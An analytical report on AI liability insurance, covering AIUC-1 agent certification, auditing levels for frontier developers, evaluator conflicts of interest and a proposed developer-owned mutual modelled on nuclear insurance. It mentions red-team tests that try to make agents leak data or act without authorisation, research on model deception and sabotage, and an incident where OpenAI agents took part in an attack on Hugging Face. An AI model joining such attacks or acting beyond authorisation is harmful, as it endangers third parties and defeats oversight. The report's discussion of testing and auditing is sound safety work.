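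The company's standard, AIUC-1, applies to AI agents. Its 51 requirements cover areas including security, human oversight and the handling of passwords and other secrets (Stan, 2026, *Lovable gets AI agent certification backed by Lloyd's insurance*). AIUC runs the technical tests, in which it tries to make the agent leak data, invent facts or take unauthorised actions. An accredited auditing firm checks the rest. Sensiba, one of these firms, says auditors must review the agent's production code, configuration and logs. AIUC then issues the certificate and repeats the technical tests every quarter. It has a conflict of interest because it also sells the insurance for which the certificate qualifies the vendor.

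An underwriter with all this information would know far more than one who relied on the 20 to 25 questions that cyber insurers used to ask. The quarterly tests matter because a vendor may change its model or its instructions several times in a policy year. The auditors can also check some of what tests of the agent leave out, such as whether the vendor actually has a person check the agent's decisions.

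However, the security executive Lenny Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that AIUC-1 doesn't define an AI agent, so the vendor chooses which of its agents to have tested and certified, and with which tools and data. The payment company could certify the agent that answers customers' questions and leave out the one that moves their money. An insurer could guard against this by covering only the certified agent. He advises buyers to check which agent, tools, model versions and data the audit covered.

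In February 2026, ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, became the first company with a policy based on AIUC-1. ElevenLabs says its voice agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories, and that some of the tests were modelled on failures that had happened elsewhere. It says the tests confirmed that the agents were robust but doesn't say how many they failed. Even if they failed none, the 3/*n* rule would only rule out a failure rate above roughly one in 1,900 on tests of that kind. The rate in ordinary calls should be lower, since the tests were designed to provoke failures, but the tests alone can't show how much lower. ElevenLabs has more than three million agents in use, so even a very low rate could produce frequent errors.

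Customers who build on ElevenLabs' platform can certify their own agents faster, because the platform already meets up to three-quarters of the requirements. One customer, whose agent answers questions about property, finished in four weeks. Sharing a platform reduces the testing each agent needs, but it also means many of the insured agents will rely on the same safeguards and could fail together.

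Lovable, whose coding agent builds software mostly for non-programmers, also obtained a certificate in August 2026. Stan reports that its customers have cover through Lloyd's. Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million* reports AIUC's claim in July 2025 that its policies covered losses of up to $50 million and had the backing of leading insurers, which it didn't name. According to Zeltser, the founders also argue that AIUC would itself lose money if a certified agent caused a loss. The strength of that incentive depends on how AIUC and the insurers behind it split each loss, which the public accounts of its policies don't disclose.

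AIUC promises prices that reflect how safe an agent is, which would address Schwarcz and Wolff's complaint that crude premiums give companies no reason to improve. But ElevenLabs' announcement doesn't state the premium, limit or insurer, and Rune Kvist, AIUC's chief executive, told Goldman only that systems that pass the audit could get better terms.

### Lawsuits and live monitoring

Testudo, the firm whose count of lawsuits CSIS cited, starts from litigation instead of tests, following court cases over generative AI to learn which uses lead to claims. Apollo, Atrium and QBE back its policies, according to insureyouragent-com.pages.dev, a guide for buyers of AI insurance. Testudo probably aims at smaller companies than Armilla does. An April 2026 market survey by agentinsured-eu.pages.dev directed companies with revenue above $500 million to Armilla, Munich Re or tailor-made Lloyd's policies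 for higher limits.

Lukasz Szpruch of the University of Edinburgh and the Alan Turing Institute told Buckley's panel, without naming any firm, that underwriting from broad trends in litigation is unlikely to make AI systems safer. Court records would not show that one company had become more careful. But lawsuits provide information that tests can't. In the payment example, tests can show how often the agent makes a mistake, but not that one uncaught mistake in 50 leads to a claim or that the average claim costs $500,000. An underwriter needs both kinds of evidence, so a firm that specialises in one will have to get the other from another source.

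Harbor, a newer firm, plans to monitor every agent a company runs continuously instead of testing agents at intervals. It would block bad actions before they happen and insure the remaining risk, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). Harbor would see real payments instead of invented ones, and would learn about near misses that never lead to a claim. It raised $10 million in October 2026. Even with nothing spent on salaries, that would pay for only 20 claims of the size in the payment example, so Harbor will probably need other insurers' capital to grow.

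### Where the testing stops

The named customers of these firms use AI in a particular product, such as a loan model or a voice agent, and the insurer tests that product. This is the right thing to test when a deployer wants cover. Galdon-Clavell compares the underlying model to an engine, since an excellent engine doesn't make a car safe, and an excellent model can still create new risks when a company adapts it to its own purpose or people use it for something unexpected.

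A frontier developer's risk extends well beyond one product. An insurer that had tested a coding agent thousands of times would know very little about how the developer trained the underlying model, how well it protects its systems from theft, or what its unreleased models can do. The insurer would not know what other customers were doing with the model either. AIUC-1 includes requirements about catastrophic misuse, but a vendor can meet them by implementing safeguards or by documenting them, according to CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1*. That may be enough for a company that sells a voice agent, but an underwriter would learn almost nothing from it about whether a frontier developer's safeguards would stop someone determined to build a weapon.

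ElevenLabs comes closest to being an exception, because it trains its own voice models as well as selling agents. However, its insurance covers what the agents do, such as giving a customer wrong information, and the published tests are of the agents' behaviour. Mosaic also offers its policy to AI developers, but the limit of 15 million, assuming it is in US dollars, would have covered 1 percent of Anthropic's copyright settlement.

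AIUC also aims to underwrite frontier AI systems, which is how Kvist describes its work in Cosmos Institute's *What Will You Build For*. Trout, Dattani and Kvist concede in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* that insurers still lack good risk models for such systems and can't reward careful developers without them. They say that AIUC and a handful of other organisations are working on these models. Rajiv Dattani, another of AIUC's founders, has since proposed a separate insurer for the frontier developers themselves. Under the plan in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026), the developers would put their own money into a jointly owned mutual, which would enforce safety standards and have members review one another's incidents.

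## The view that independent evaluators should supply the evidence

Armilla and AIUC test AI systems and then sell insurance on them. Joerg Proeve objects that a test result is not independent when it comes from the company selling the policy. In Insurance Thought Leadership, he proposes an organisation that would stand between insurer and customer and turn technical findings into data that underwriters can use to set prices. He compares it to a credit rating agency, which examines borrowers and grades them for lenders. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) set out what such an organisation, which they call an auditor, would need to see inside a frontier developer.

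### Why evidence from either side falls short

A developer knows its systems best but has a commercial reason to judge them safe. Brundage and colleagues point to the Boeing 737 MAX, which had one crash in 2018 and another in 2019, killing 346 people in total. The US aviation regulator had let Boeing certify 96 percent of the aircraft's parts itself. In internal surveys, 39 percent of the Boeing employees who did this work on the regulator's behalf said they felt undue pressure from management. A developer's safety team can face similar pressure as a release date approaches.

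An insurer has a financial reason to judge accurately. But customers fear that it will use their data in a dispute, and the insurer fears liability for any weakness it finds and ignores.

An independent evaluator would only partly remove these fears. If it gives the insurer its full findings, both fears remain. If it gives only a grade, the customer keeps its secrets and nobody can blame the insurer for ignoring a flaw it wasn't told about. But the underwriter then has little to put into a causal risk model, because a grade doesn't include the payment agent's error rate or the share of errors that the reviewers catch.

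A better argument for using a third party is that many insurers can use the same audit. A developer might open its records to one team of auditors under strict confidentiality, but seems unlikely to do so for twenty insurers in turn.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four grades of audit, which they call AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The level measures how far an outsider can trust the auditor's conclusion, not how safe the company is. An audit at a high level could still find that a company's safeguards are very poor, so an underwriter would need to know both the level and the conclusion.

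At every level, the auditor is supposed to relate its findings to the whole company. A developer's public chatbot may be well controlled while a riskier model runs internally, or while thieves could easily copy the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work).

In an **AAL-1** audit, the auditors examine one system over a few weeks to a few months. They query the model through the same kind of connection that customers' software uses, with the safety filters on and off. They can read the model's written reasoning and some internal documents, and interview a few key staff. They take most of what the company says about its training and procedures on trust. They might conclude, for example, that in three weeks they found no evidence that the model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. They could miss abilities that only more skilled testing would reveal, and anything the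 company chose to hide.

An AAL-2 audit takes months and relies mainly on evidence that the auditors gather themselves. They see samples of training and testing logs, records of past incidents and the documents behind release decisions. They also repeat some of the company's tests and check that the model they examined is the one customers are using. They could conclude that the company reported its test results honestly and followed its own rules for a particular release, assuming that the samples are representative and that nobody is actively deceiving them.

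AAL-3 is a multi-year engagement in which the auditors may examine any system or decision, have full access to the models, and continuously monitor training and computing power use. They could conclude that the company has carried out no large training run in secret, but they have to trust that their monitoring equipment works and that at least one of them is honest and competent.

Under **AAL-4**, evaluators assume that the company will cheat wherever it can. Brundage and colleagues intend it for uses such as checking compliance with an agreement between the United States and China. Several separately chosen teams would make unannounced inspections, and the hardware would provide proof of what it had run. Only a completely new method of evasion, or an unknown flaw in well-studied cryptography, should defeat these checks.

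In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged that only AAL-1 was achievable, and said that auditors had already carried out early pilots. They expected AAL-2 to be ready by mid-2026 if companies invested in standard methods and ways to protect their secrets. With heavy investment, AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but they called both dates uncertain. They roughly estimated that AAL-1 would cost $300,000 to $600,000, AAL-2 $1 million or more, and the two highest levels several million dollars a year. They recommended AAL-1 for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones.

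### Which level a policy would need

Brundage and colleagues do not say which level suits which kind of insurance, but readers can infer it from what the auditors accept without checking at each level.

To insure a single payment company, an underwriter mostly needs tests of that company's agent and a review of its procedures. An AAL-1 audit of the underlying model would add some information, such as how easily an attacker can get past the model's safeguards, but the underwriter would seldom need more than that.

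An insurer with 1,000 such customers on one model worries more about a defect that affects all of them. It would want to know whether the developer tests each update properly and follows its own release rules, and finding out requires AAL-2. A $1 million audit spread over the 1,000 policies would cost $1,000 per policy, or 5 percent of the $20,000 premium.

AAL-2 would probably also be enough for a developer's own errors-and-omissions cover. The auditors assume that nobody is deceiving them, but this is less dangerous here because an insurer can usually refuse to pay if the policyholder lied about something important in its application.

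That remedy is much weaker for catastrophic risks. The insurer might discover the lie only after the disaster, and if it then refused to pay, the victims could go uncompensated. The risk also depends heavily on unreleased models and on the security of the weights, which AAL-1 barely covers and AAL-2 only samples. An underwriter would want at least AAL-3, which nobody could yet provide when the proposal appeared. AAL-4 seems more than a private insurer would need.

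So independent audits could help with ordinary policies sooner than with the cover that frontier developers most lack. Brundage and colleagues seem to agree. They expect insurance to work mainly for the risks of deploying and using AI, and describe the risks of developing frontier models as "fundamentally uncertain".

### What evaluators produce and whether insurers use it

Several organisations already examine frontier models using some non-public information. METR, a non-profit, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models. Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first AAL-1 audits. METR also assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and used OpenAI's private statements about its plans to estimate how capable later models would be. Underwriters need that kind of forecast because they have to set prices for the coming year.

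Apollo Research, another non-profit, focuses on whether models deceive people. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body with more than 100 technical staff, has worked with its US counterpart to test models before release, and they found safety problems that the developers then fixed. The institute publishes more about its methods and results than most government evaluators do, but the amount is still limited.

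These evaluators mostly describe what a model can do and how it tends to behave. An underwriter could learn from them that a model can write working attack code, but not how many users will ask for it, what damage they will do or whether a court will hold the developer liable. Proeve makes a similar complaint about Holistic AI and Credo AI, whose software scores AI systems for bias and robustness. The two companies built it for compliance teams, so it shows whether a system meets a regulatory standard but not how likely a claim is or what it would cost.

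A search of the news found no agreement between an insurer and an evaluator of frontier models, though a private one may exist. Miles Brundage, the auditing proposal's lead author, said he had "a lot of conversations with insurers". He told Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*, that insurers might one day require audits before covering companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

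The nearest existing arrangement is for AI agents. The AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, now offers a package with AIUC that combines AIUC-1 certification with a SOC 2 examination, a common check on how a service company protects data. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls the package a promising step.

Insurers use third-party evidence in older industries. In the European Union, an accredited outside body must examine high-risk products before they go on sale. Insurers base their prices on such evidence, according to Brundage and colleagues. But an AI developer may change its model within days of an audit, whereas a toy or a radio stays the same after it is tested.

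### Who owns and pays the evaluator

AIUC tests agents and sells the insurance, and it also accredits the firms that audit companies against its standard, as Zeltser points out. By contrast, the accountants' body governs SOC 2, and separately accredited organisations issue certificates for ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Proeve reports that the insurer Beazley carries the risk on AIUC's policies. Beazley therefore relies on tests, certificates and auditors that all depend on AIUC, which also sells the policies.

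The firms involved with AIUC-1 also have reasons to support one another. Schellman was the first auditor AIUC accredited. Fieldguide (2026) announced that it had earned an AIUC-1 certificate for its AI agents, and its software also helps auditors carry out AIUC-1 audits. The announcement quotes praise from Avani Desai, Schellman's chief executive. None of this shows that the audits are poor, but an underwriter should hesitate to treat these firms' endorsements as separate pieces of evidence.

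An auditor that doesn't sell insurance still usually gets its income from the company it audits. Arthur Andersen earned $25 million from auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million from advising it, and failed to stop the fraud that destroyed Enron. Evaluators of frontier models also depend on developers for access, so a developer that dislikes one report can refuse to let the evaluator test its next model.

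In 2026, METR investigated an incident in which OpenAI's agents had taken part in an attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the investigation used about $400,000 of computing credits that OpenAI provided free. The credits alone fall within the range Brundage and colleagues estimated for an entire AAL-1 audit. Without them, METR would have needed another source for a large sum, though this doesn't show that it went easy on OpenAI.

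Some supporters of the auditing proposal also have an interest in it. Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, leads the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that promotes audits of frontier developers. By January 2026 it had raised $7.5 million, some of it from AIUC. Brundage told Kahn that AIUC gave money because it sees audits as valuable for checking compliance with the standards it writes. Two of the proposal's 48 authors, Cristian Trout and Rajiv Dattani, listed AIUC as their employer. The mutual that Dattani has since proposed would also need someone to assess its members.

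The proposal recommends that governments buying from frontier AI companies insist that those companies carry explicit cover for AI risks, which would clearly help AIUC. Three authors from METR and two from Apollo Research could also gain, since their organisations might carry out the audits. However, Brundage says in *The Launch of AVERI* that no donor provides a majority of the institute's money. The proposal also expresses doubts about insuring frontier development, although AIUC aims to do so, and it calls for auditors to keep their audits strictly separate from other business. Readers have good reason to treat the recommendation on compulsory cover with caution, but these interests have much less bearing on the description of the four levels.

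Evaluators also face accusations of political bias. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that critics have attacked some of them for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that has funded much research on catastrophic AI risk. An underwriter would worry about bias in either direction, because an alarmist evaluator would lead it to charge too much and a lenient one would lead it to charge too little.

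### How far the rating agency comparison holds

Credit rating agencies show that lenders will take an outsider's grade into account, but also that such a system can fail badly. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the agencies gave their highest grade to many securities backed by American home loans, and large numbers of these securities later suffered heavy losses. The banks that assembled the securities chose and paid the agency, so an agency that was too strict could lose the work to a rival. The agencies' models also underestimated how many borrowers would default at the same time.

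An AI rating agency paid by developers would have both weaknesses from the start. Its task would also be harder than grading ordinary company bonds, because agencies can check their bond grades against decades of defaults. Frontier AI is more like the mortgage securities, because it is new and complicated, and a single cause could produce widespread losses.

The buyers of those securities had their own money at stake, as did the insurers that guaranteed them, and many trusted the ratings anyway. Insurers may therefore not question an evaluator's work even when they have a financial stake in its accuracy. Proeve says the market needs at least one credible source of evidence, but if it has only one, one mistake could lead every insurer to underprice the same risk.

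Regulation also strengthened the agencies' position. Feldblum (2021), in *Rating Agencies*, lists US Securities and Exchange Commission rules among the causes of their rapid growth. When rules require a grade, companies have to buy one even if it is uninformative. The same could happen with compulsory AI audits.

Insurers have not always wanted a stricter check on ratings. *An NAIC plan to second-guess bond ratings is ‘nonsensical’, insurers say* describes their opposition to a proposal that would have let the NAIC, the association of US state insurance regulators, overrule rating agencies. Insurers own many bonds and can generally hold less capital against highly rated ones, so they can benefit from generous ratings. An insurer could also benefit from a generous rating of an AI developer, at least until claims arrive, because the rating would justify selling more policies.

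### Proposed safeguards

The simplest reply to these objections is that evaluators can disclose their conflicts of interest. METR, AVERI and other evaluators have formed the AI Evaluator Forum, whose first standard, AEF-1, requires this disclosure and forbids payment that depends on the result. Standard contract terms would also make it harder for a developer to shop around for a lenient auditor. Brundage regards AEF-1 as only an early "bronze standard".

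Limits on financial dependence are harder to apply. In other fields, an auditor's independence comes into question if one client provides more than 10 or 15 percent of its fees. To stay within 10 percent, a firm needs at least ten clients, and there are barely that many frontier developers. Brundage and colleagues concede that the threshold may have to be higher, or that auditors may need other kinds of client.

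They also want an official body to accredit auditors, inspect their work and remove those who do poor work. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the US Congress created after Enron collapsed. Its inspectors still find auditors who follow checklists mechanically and give too little attention to detail, so a similar body would reduce careless auditing but not eliminate it.

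Governments have begun to ask for outside checks before deciding who may do them. An accord between the White House and large AI companies, released on 29 September 2026, calls for outside auditors or evaluators. Desai, whose firm sells such audits, complains that the accord doesn't define independence or specify who is qualified. California's legislature has passed S.B. 813, which would have a state agency certify independent verifiers by January 2028. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a single body to accredit evaluators and manage their funding.

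Changing who pays would deal with the conflict more directly. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the money could come from insurers, a fund run by a regulator, a levy on the industry or large customers. At AAL-3, they would bar the audited company from paying the auditor. They consider insurers a natural source of funding because an insurer loses money when an audit is wrong. Proeve's objection to insurers doing their own testing would be weaker if several insurers shared the cost and none controlled the auditor.

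Brundage and colleagues admit that there is little evidence on how well these alternatives work, and cite one exception, a field experiment on pollution audits in Gujarat, India. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. The researchers assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less. Measuring a chimney's emissions a second time is fairly cheap, but to recheck an audit of a frontier developer, a second team would need the same access as the first.

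## The view that frontier developers need an insurer of their own

An outside evaluator sees only what a developer agrees to show it. Trout proposes that developers instead insure one another through a shared insurer, which could draw on the experts they already employ. Each developer would then lose money when another had an accident, so its engineers would have a reason to help the insurer judge the risk.

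The Centre for the Governance of AI and the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative funded the paper that sets out this plan. Trout now works for AIUC but finished the work before joining the company. Rajiv Dattani of AIUC and Daniel Schwarcz, who are on opposite sides of the argument, commented on the paper.

### A mutual, or a pool of insurers

A mutual is an insurer owned by its policyholders, who share its losses and get back any surplus. Suppose five developers form one with equal shares, and one of them causes $1 billion of harm. The other four would pay $800 million of it, so they have good reason to ask beforehand whether that developer is careful, and they employ people who can judge. An ordinary insurer would have the same reason but far fewer such people. Trout adds that nearly all the best-known cases of insurers making an industry safer involve mutuals.

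The members could also lend engineers to the mutual. Trout takes this idea from the nuclear industry, where power companies lend staff to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a body they set up to inspect one another's plants. INPO is not an insurer, though. An engineer on loan to an AI mutual could not inspect a rival without learning its secrets, and would have a conflict of interest when inspecting their own employer. The mutual would therefore need permanent staff for at least the most sensitive work.

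If the developers failed to organise, Trout would have the government make insurers form a joint underwriting association, in which many insurers pool their capital to cover a risk that none of them wants to take on alone. Trout expects this to lead to higher premiums, less spending on prevention and more adversarial relations with the developers. The association would also start with plenty of capital but almost no AI experts, whereas a mutual would start with plenty of experts but little capital.

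Either way there would be only one insurer, which Trout considers an advantage. When several insurers compete, one may pay to find a better safeguard, and a rival can then offer the newly safer customer a lower price. Schwarcz and Kenneth Abraham made this point in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022), which is generally sceptical of insurers as regulators. By Trout's account, they also accept that niche insurers can be good at reducing losses. An insurer that covers one industry sees the same hazards repeatedly, gets to know the companies, and can spread an engineer's salary over all its policies.

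In a later essay, Trout writes that even the sceptics agree that a dedicated body with the power and incentive to model catastrophic risks "works". That seems to overstate what the sceptics conceded. A niche insurer may be very good at preventing familiar accidents and still have little idea how likely an unprecedented one is.

### The law that would bring it about

A disaster that turned the public against AI would hurt every developer, but each would rather leave the cost of preventing it to the others. Trout therefore wants a law that requires the few frontier developers to carry insurance for named catastrophic harms, such as biological attacks, failures of critical infrastructure and widespread harm from AI agents. Insurers usually exclude such harms from their policies, but the law would forbid them to do so.

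Each developer would need a policy limit of about $2 billion or more. Insurers told Trout that a few of them might offer several hundred million dollars of cover at a high price, but Trout expects the market to fail much above $500 million. The law would require more cover than insurers will sell, which would push the developers towards a mutual. A law that required many companies to buy about $100 million of cover each would not have this effect, because insurers would compete for the business and wait to learn about the risk from claims. One insider told Trout that, at worst, insurers would add catastrophic AI risk to the work of someone who was already busy.

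The law would also rule out captives. Google and Microsoft already use captives for other risks, and Trout expects the largest developers to meet any insurance requirement this way if they can. A captive may understand the risk well, but it answers to its parent company and has no reason to share what it learns with competitors. If the richest developers used captives, too few others would remain to form a mutual.

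Finally, the insurer would need a strong financial rating, such as an A from AM Best, an agency that rates insurers. Trout hopes this would help the insurer resist pressure from developers to charge too little.

A limit of $2 billion would not cover a true catastrophe. Trout puts the cost of NotPetya, a 2017 cyberattack, at roughly $10 billion. Proponents reply that the main purpose of the cover is to make somebody study the risk, and that beyond a certain size of loss, more cover would probably not lead to more care.

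### How nuclear insurers judge reactors

American nuclear power has both kinds of insurer. American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), a joint underwriting association, covers claims from the public after an accident. It had 22 member companies in 2020, including State Farm, Liberty Mutual and the American arms of Swiss Re and Munich Re, according to the Connecticut Insurance Department's *Order Adopting Report of Examination*. None of them carried more than 13 percent of the US liability risk, and they passed on about a third of the total to reinsurers.

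According to American Nuclear Insurers' *Engineering*, ANI's engineering department includes engineers, former plant operators and radiation protection specialists. They inspect each plant and give it an Engineering Rating Factor, which can add a surcharge to the premium. Trout reports that these ratings agree with the findings of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, and with a safety index that INPO mostly keeps private. This suggests that ANI can tell a well-run plant from a badly run one, although the agreement may come partly from shared information. American Nuclear Insurers' *Engineering for Safety* says that ANI's engineers stay in close touch with both organisations to avoid repeating their work.

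ANI can hire people who have never worked for its customers. Its head of engineering, Otto Walter, was a submarine officer in the US Navy, according to American Nuclear Insurers' *Management Team*. The Navy has run reactors since the 1950s and trains its own operators. Frontier AI has no equivalent source of experts on that scale. ANI's chief executive and its head of claims, both lawyers, have also taken courses on reactors at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

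ANI's engineers also assess reactors that nobody has built yet, which is closer to the task an AI insurer would face. Seth Breitmaier, the engineering director interviewed in WTW's *Evaluating risk for advanced nuclear* (2026), had spent 15 years at ANI working on existing plants, nuclear materials and new technologies. An AI insurer could not yet hire anyone with comparable experience of insuring frontier models.

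Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual owned by power companies, pays for damage to their plants and for cleaning up after an accident. The NRC requires at least $1.06 billion of this cover at each site, and only NEIL provides it, according to the NRC's *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. Like ANI, NEIL uses nuclear engineers, some on staff and some on contract. AM Best notes that after a large loss, NEIL can demand ten times a member's annual premium. It has never done so, but members must have a good credit rating or put up collateral in case it does.

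NEIL is a weaker precedent for Trout's plan than it first appears, because it insures its members' own property. A power company has a strong incentive to protect a reactor worth billions, whoever insures it. The AI mutual would mainly pay outsiders harmed by its members. In nuclear power, ANI provides that kind of coverage, and it is owned by insurers.

The part of the nuclear system most like Trout's mutual is the rule for paying for large accidents. If claims exceed the $500 million that ANI covers at a site, every operator in the country must contribute up to about $158 million per reactor. With 95 reactors in the scheme, operators could contribute up to about $15 billion in total. Each company therefore has a financial stake in the others' safety, as Trout wants for AI.

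### Whether the government forced insurers to take part

Trout cites American Nuclear Insurers (ANI) as a case of the government forcing insurers to offer cover. However, ANI describes itself as voluntary. According to the timeline in its *About Us*, its predecessors were founded in 1956, a year before Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which required reactor owners to have cover.

The Act also made the business much less frightening for insurers. Wood (1981) explains in *Nuclear Liability After Three Mile Island* that insurers offered $60 million of cover, the government added $500 million at low rates, and nobody could sue a reactor's owner for more than the total. Gudgel (2023), in *Insurance and the public–private management of risk*, calls the arrangement a partnership between government, insurers and power companies. It shows that insurers will pool their money when the state takes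 the largest losses, but not that a state can force them to.

Insurers have remained cautious ever since. ANI's limit has risen from $60 million in 1957 to $500 million, but the 1957 limit would be worth almost $700 million today. After nearly 70 years of inspecting reactors, the insurers have a lower limit in real terms than when they started. But Trout points out that they now pass less of the risk to reinsurers, which suggests growing confidence.

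### Whether insurers knew the odds better than the government

Trout argues that insurers can price a rare disaster if they knowingly take it on. The main evidence is that nuclear insurers estimated the chance of a serious accident at about 1 in 400 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year), while a 1975 government study estimated it at 1 in 20,000. Trout says that insurers' pricing was remarkably accurate "at least as early as the 1970s".

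In *Design, Costs, and Acceptability of an Electric Utility Self-Insurance Pool*, Chernick, Fairley and colleagues (1981) calculated the figure of 1 in 400 from premiums; no insurer published it. ANI charged an average of $380,000 a year per reactor for liability cover. Expenses took an estimated 30 percent, which left $266,000 for claims, nearly all of it for major accidents. If a major accident cost ANI between $73 million and $93 million, the premium would cover one such accident every 280 to 350 reactor-years. After adjusting for interest and refunds, and making similar calculations for the other nuclear policies, they settled on about 1 in 400, with extremes of 1 in 200 and 1 in 750.

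But these premiums were from 1981, two years after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Chernick and colleagues counted 517 reactor-years at American plants of the usual type, with one accident bad enough to close a reactor for good. Simple division gives roughly 1 in 500 per reactor-year, so the insurers' figure shows no special foresight. It was also for a very large claim, whereas the government's was for a melted core. Chernick and colleagues say that the two figures are not necessarily inconsistent.

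Wood provides better evidence for Trout's view, using premiums charged in 1973. Insurers then charged $1,000 per million dollars of cover in the top layer. About 58 percent of that was available for claims, so they would break even if an accident that large happened once in about 1,700 reactor-years. For an accident as costly to the public as Three Mile Island, the same method gives a rate of about one in 1,060 reactor-years, while the government study implied one in 33,000. Three Mile Island happened after about 500 reactor-years. On that single case, the insurers were wrong by a factor of two and the government by a factor of 66.

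So the odds implied by premiums set before the accident came closer than the government engineers' estimates, but it is less clear that this was because insurers understood reactors. Wood stresses that no insurer stated these odds, or perhaps even thought of them. The manager of the insurance pools said that no company would tie up its money for less than $1,000 per million dollars of cover, which was exactly the price of the top layer. Insurers who wanted a minimum return on their capital would have charged that much even if they knew nothing about reactors. Wood adds that the pools had ample opportunity to collude on prices.

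Later studies did not settle the matter quickly. In August 1982 the NRC (1982) told its licensing boards about a study that had estimated the risk from near misses as well as from Three Mile Island. The study estimated that severe core damage would occur once in every 220 to 590 reactor-years, close to the insurers' figure. INPO and the power companies reviewed the study and concluded that its estimate was 30 times too high, as the NRC (1983) recorded, which would put the rate at about once in every 7,000 to 18,000 reactor-years. INPO had counted more recent years of operation and given credit for repairs made since the accident. Trout cites the NRC's *Changes in Probability of Core Damage Accidents* (1992), which also relies on near misses, to show that the insurers were right.

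### How far frontier AI resembles nuclear power

A reactor runs for decades and changes only gradually, so an engineer's rating is still useful a year later. A frontier developer may release several models within that year.

Many reactors also share a design, so an inspector can apply lessons from one plant to the next. Even so, owners have struggled to produce comparable estimates of risk. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of the nuclear industry, compared the Wolf Creek plant in Kansas with the Callaway plant in Missouri, which were built to be identical. According to the owners' estimates, some events were 10 to 20 times more likely to damage the core at Callaway than at Wolf Creek. The group blamed the NRC for not setting minimum standards for the calculations. An AI insurer that relied on developers' own safety estimates would face the same problem, and would have no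 identical systems to compare to detect it.

ANI also depends heavily on the NRC, which can inspect any plant and order it to shut down. ANI's administrative costs were only $5.3 million in the year to November 2020. It could hardly have monitored the whole American nuclear industry for that sum if the NRC and INPO were not doing most of the monitoring. No American agency has comparable powers over frontier developers, so an AI mutual would have to do much more of the monitoring itself.

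Competition may be the hardest difference to overcome. For most of the industry's history, each American power company sold electricity in its own territory at regulated prices, so it lost no customers by helping another company run a plant safely. Frontier developers compete for the same customers and staff, and the details an insurer would most want, such as how a new model was trained, are often the ones a rival would most want too.

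The small number of developers does make it easier for an insurer to study each one closely. Insurers told Trout that they give far more attention to policies with limits above about $100 million than to smaller ones. A mutual with five members and $2 billion policies could assign a team of specialists to each member, which no insurer could do for thousands of deployers.

### Objections to a mutual

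Developers that own their insurer might use it to keep safety rules weak. Trout replies that no single policyholder would control the board, and that members would press one another to be careful because they share the losses. These checks should stop one reckless member from getting its way, but they would not help if all the members wanted to release models faster. An industry body can reach a much more reassuring number than a regulator's researchers, as INPO did when it reviewed the near-miss study, though INPO may have had good technical reasons.

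Trout also warns that one insurer covering the whole industry can reduce claims by keeping the usual standard of care low, because courts often decide whether a company was negligent by comparing it with the rest of its industry. The insurer may even oppose a member that wants to raise the standard. Trout proposes making developers liable for catastrophic harm whether or not they were negligent, so that the insurer can reduce claims only by reducing harm. The mutual would therefore work best with a second new law, on liability.

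Antitrust law could also be an obstacle, since it restricts agreements between competitors. Trout points to the McCarran-Ferguson Act, a 1945 law that exempts insurers from much of federal antitrust law. The exemption doesn't cover boycotts, so the mutual could not arbitrarily refuse to admit a new developer. It might not cover every safety measure either. Charging riskier members more is clearly insurance, but agreeing to delay a new model looks more like competitors limiting supply. Trout suggests that the government could signal in advance that it would not challenge the mutual on antitrust grounds.

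The last objection is that there are too few developers to spread a loss. Suppose five developers each buy $2 billion of cover, and each has a 1 percent chance a year of a loss that large. Ignoring expenses, each pays $20 million a year, and the mutual needs 20 years to collect enough for one claim. If the claim came in the first year, the mutual could raise only $1 billion from its members, even if it could demand ten times the annual premium as NEIL can. Each of the five would have to promise $3 billion to match the $15 billion that reactor owners can be made to contribute. Google could afford that, but a smaller developer might not, especially if the disaster had scared off its investors. A flaw in a training method that all five used could also produce several claims at once.

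Trout accepts that pooling works badly for risks like these, but argues that the mutual's members would have so much to lose that they would pay for better models of the risk, closer monitoring and stronger safeguards. Trout would have the government act as insurer of last resort for losses too large for the members, and charge for it, as it did with nuclear reactors under the Price-Anderson Act.

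## Whether test results predict losses over a policy year

A test measures how an AI system behaves on the day of the test, but an insurer pays for what the system does over the next twelve months. To price from tests, an underwriter at a mutual, a pool of insurers or a specialist firm would need to know how test failures translate into claims during the policy year.

### From a failure rate to a premium

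The underwriter has to estimate how often the system fails, how many of those failures lead to a claim, what each claim costs, and how claims will fall across all the policies the insurer has sold. The fullest case for starting from tests comes from Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*. The 37 authors include staff of AIUC, the insurers QBE and Generali, Anthropic and OpenAI. They call test results "quasi-actuarial data" and propose this formula:

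premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × accumulation) ÷ (1 − profit margin)

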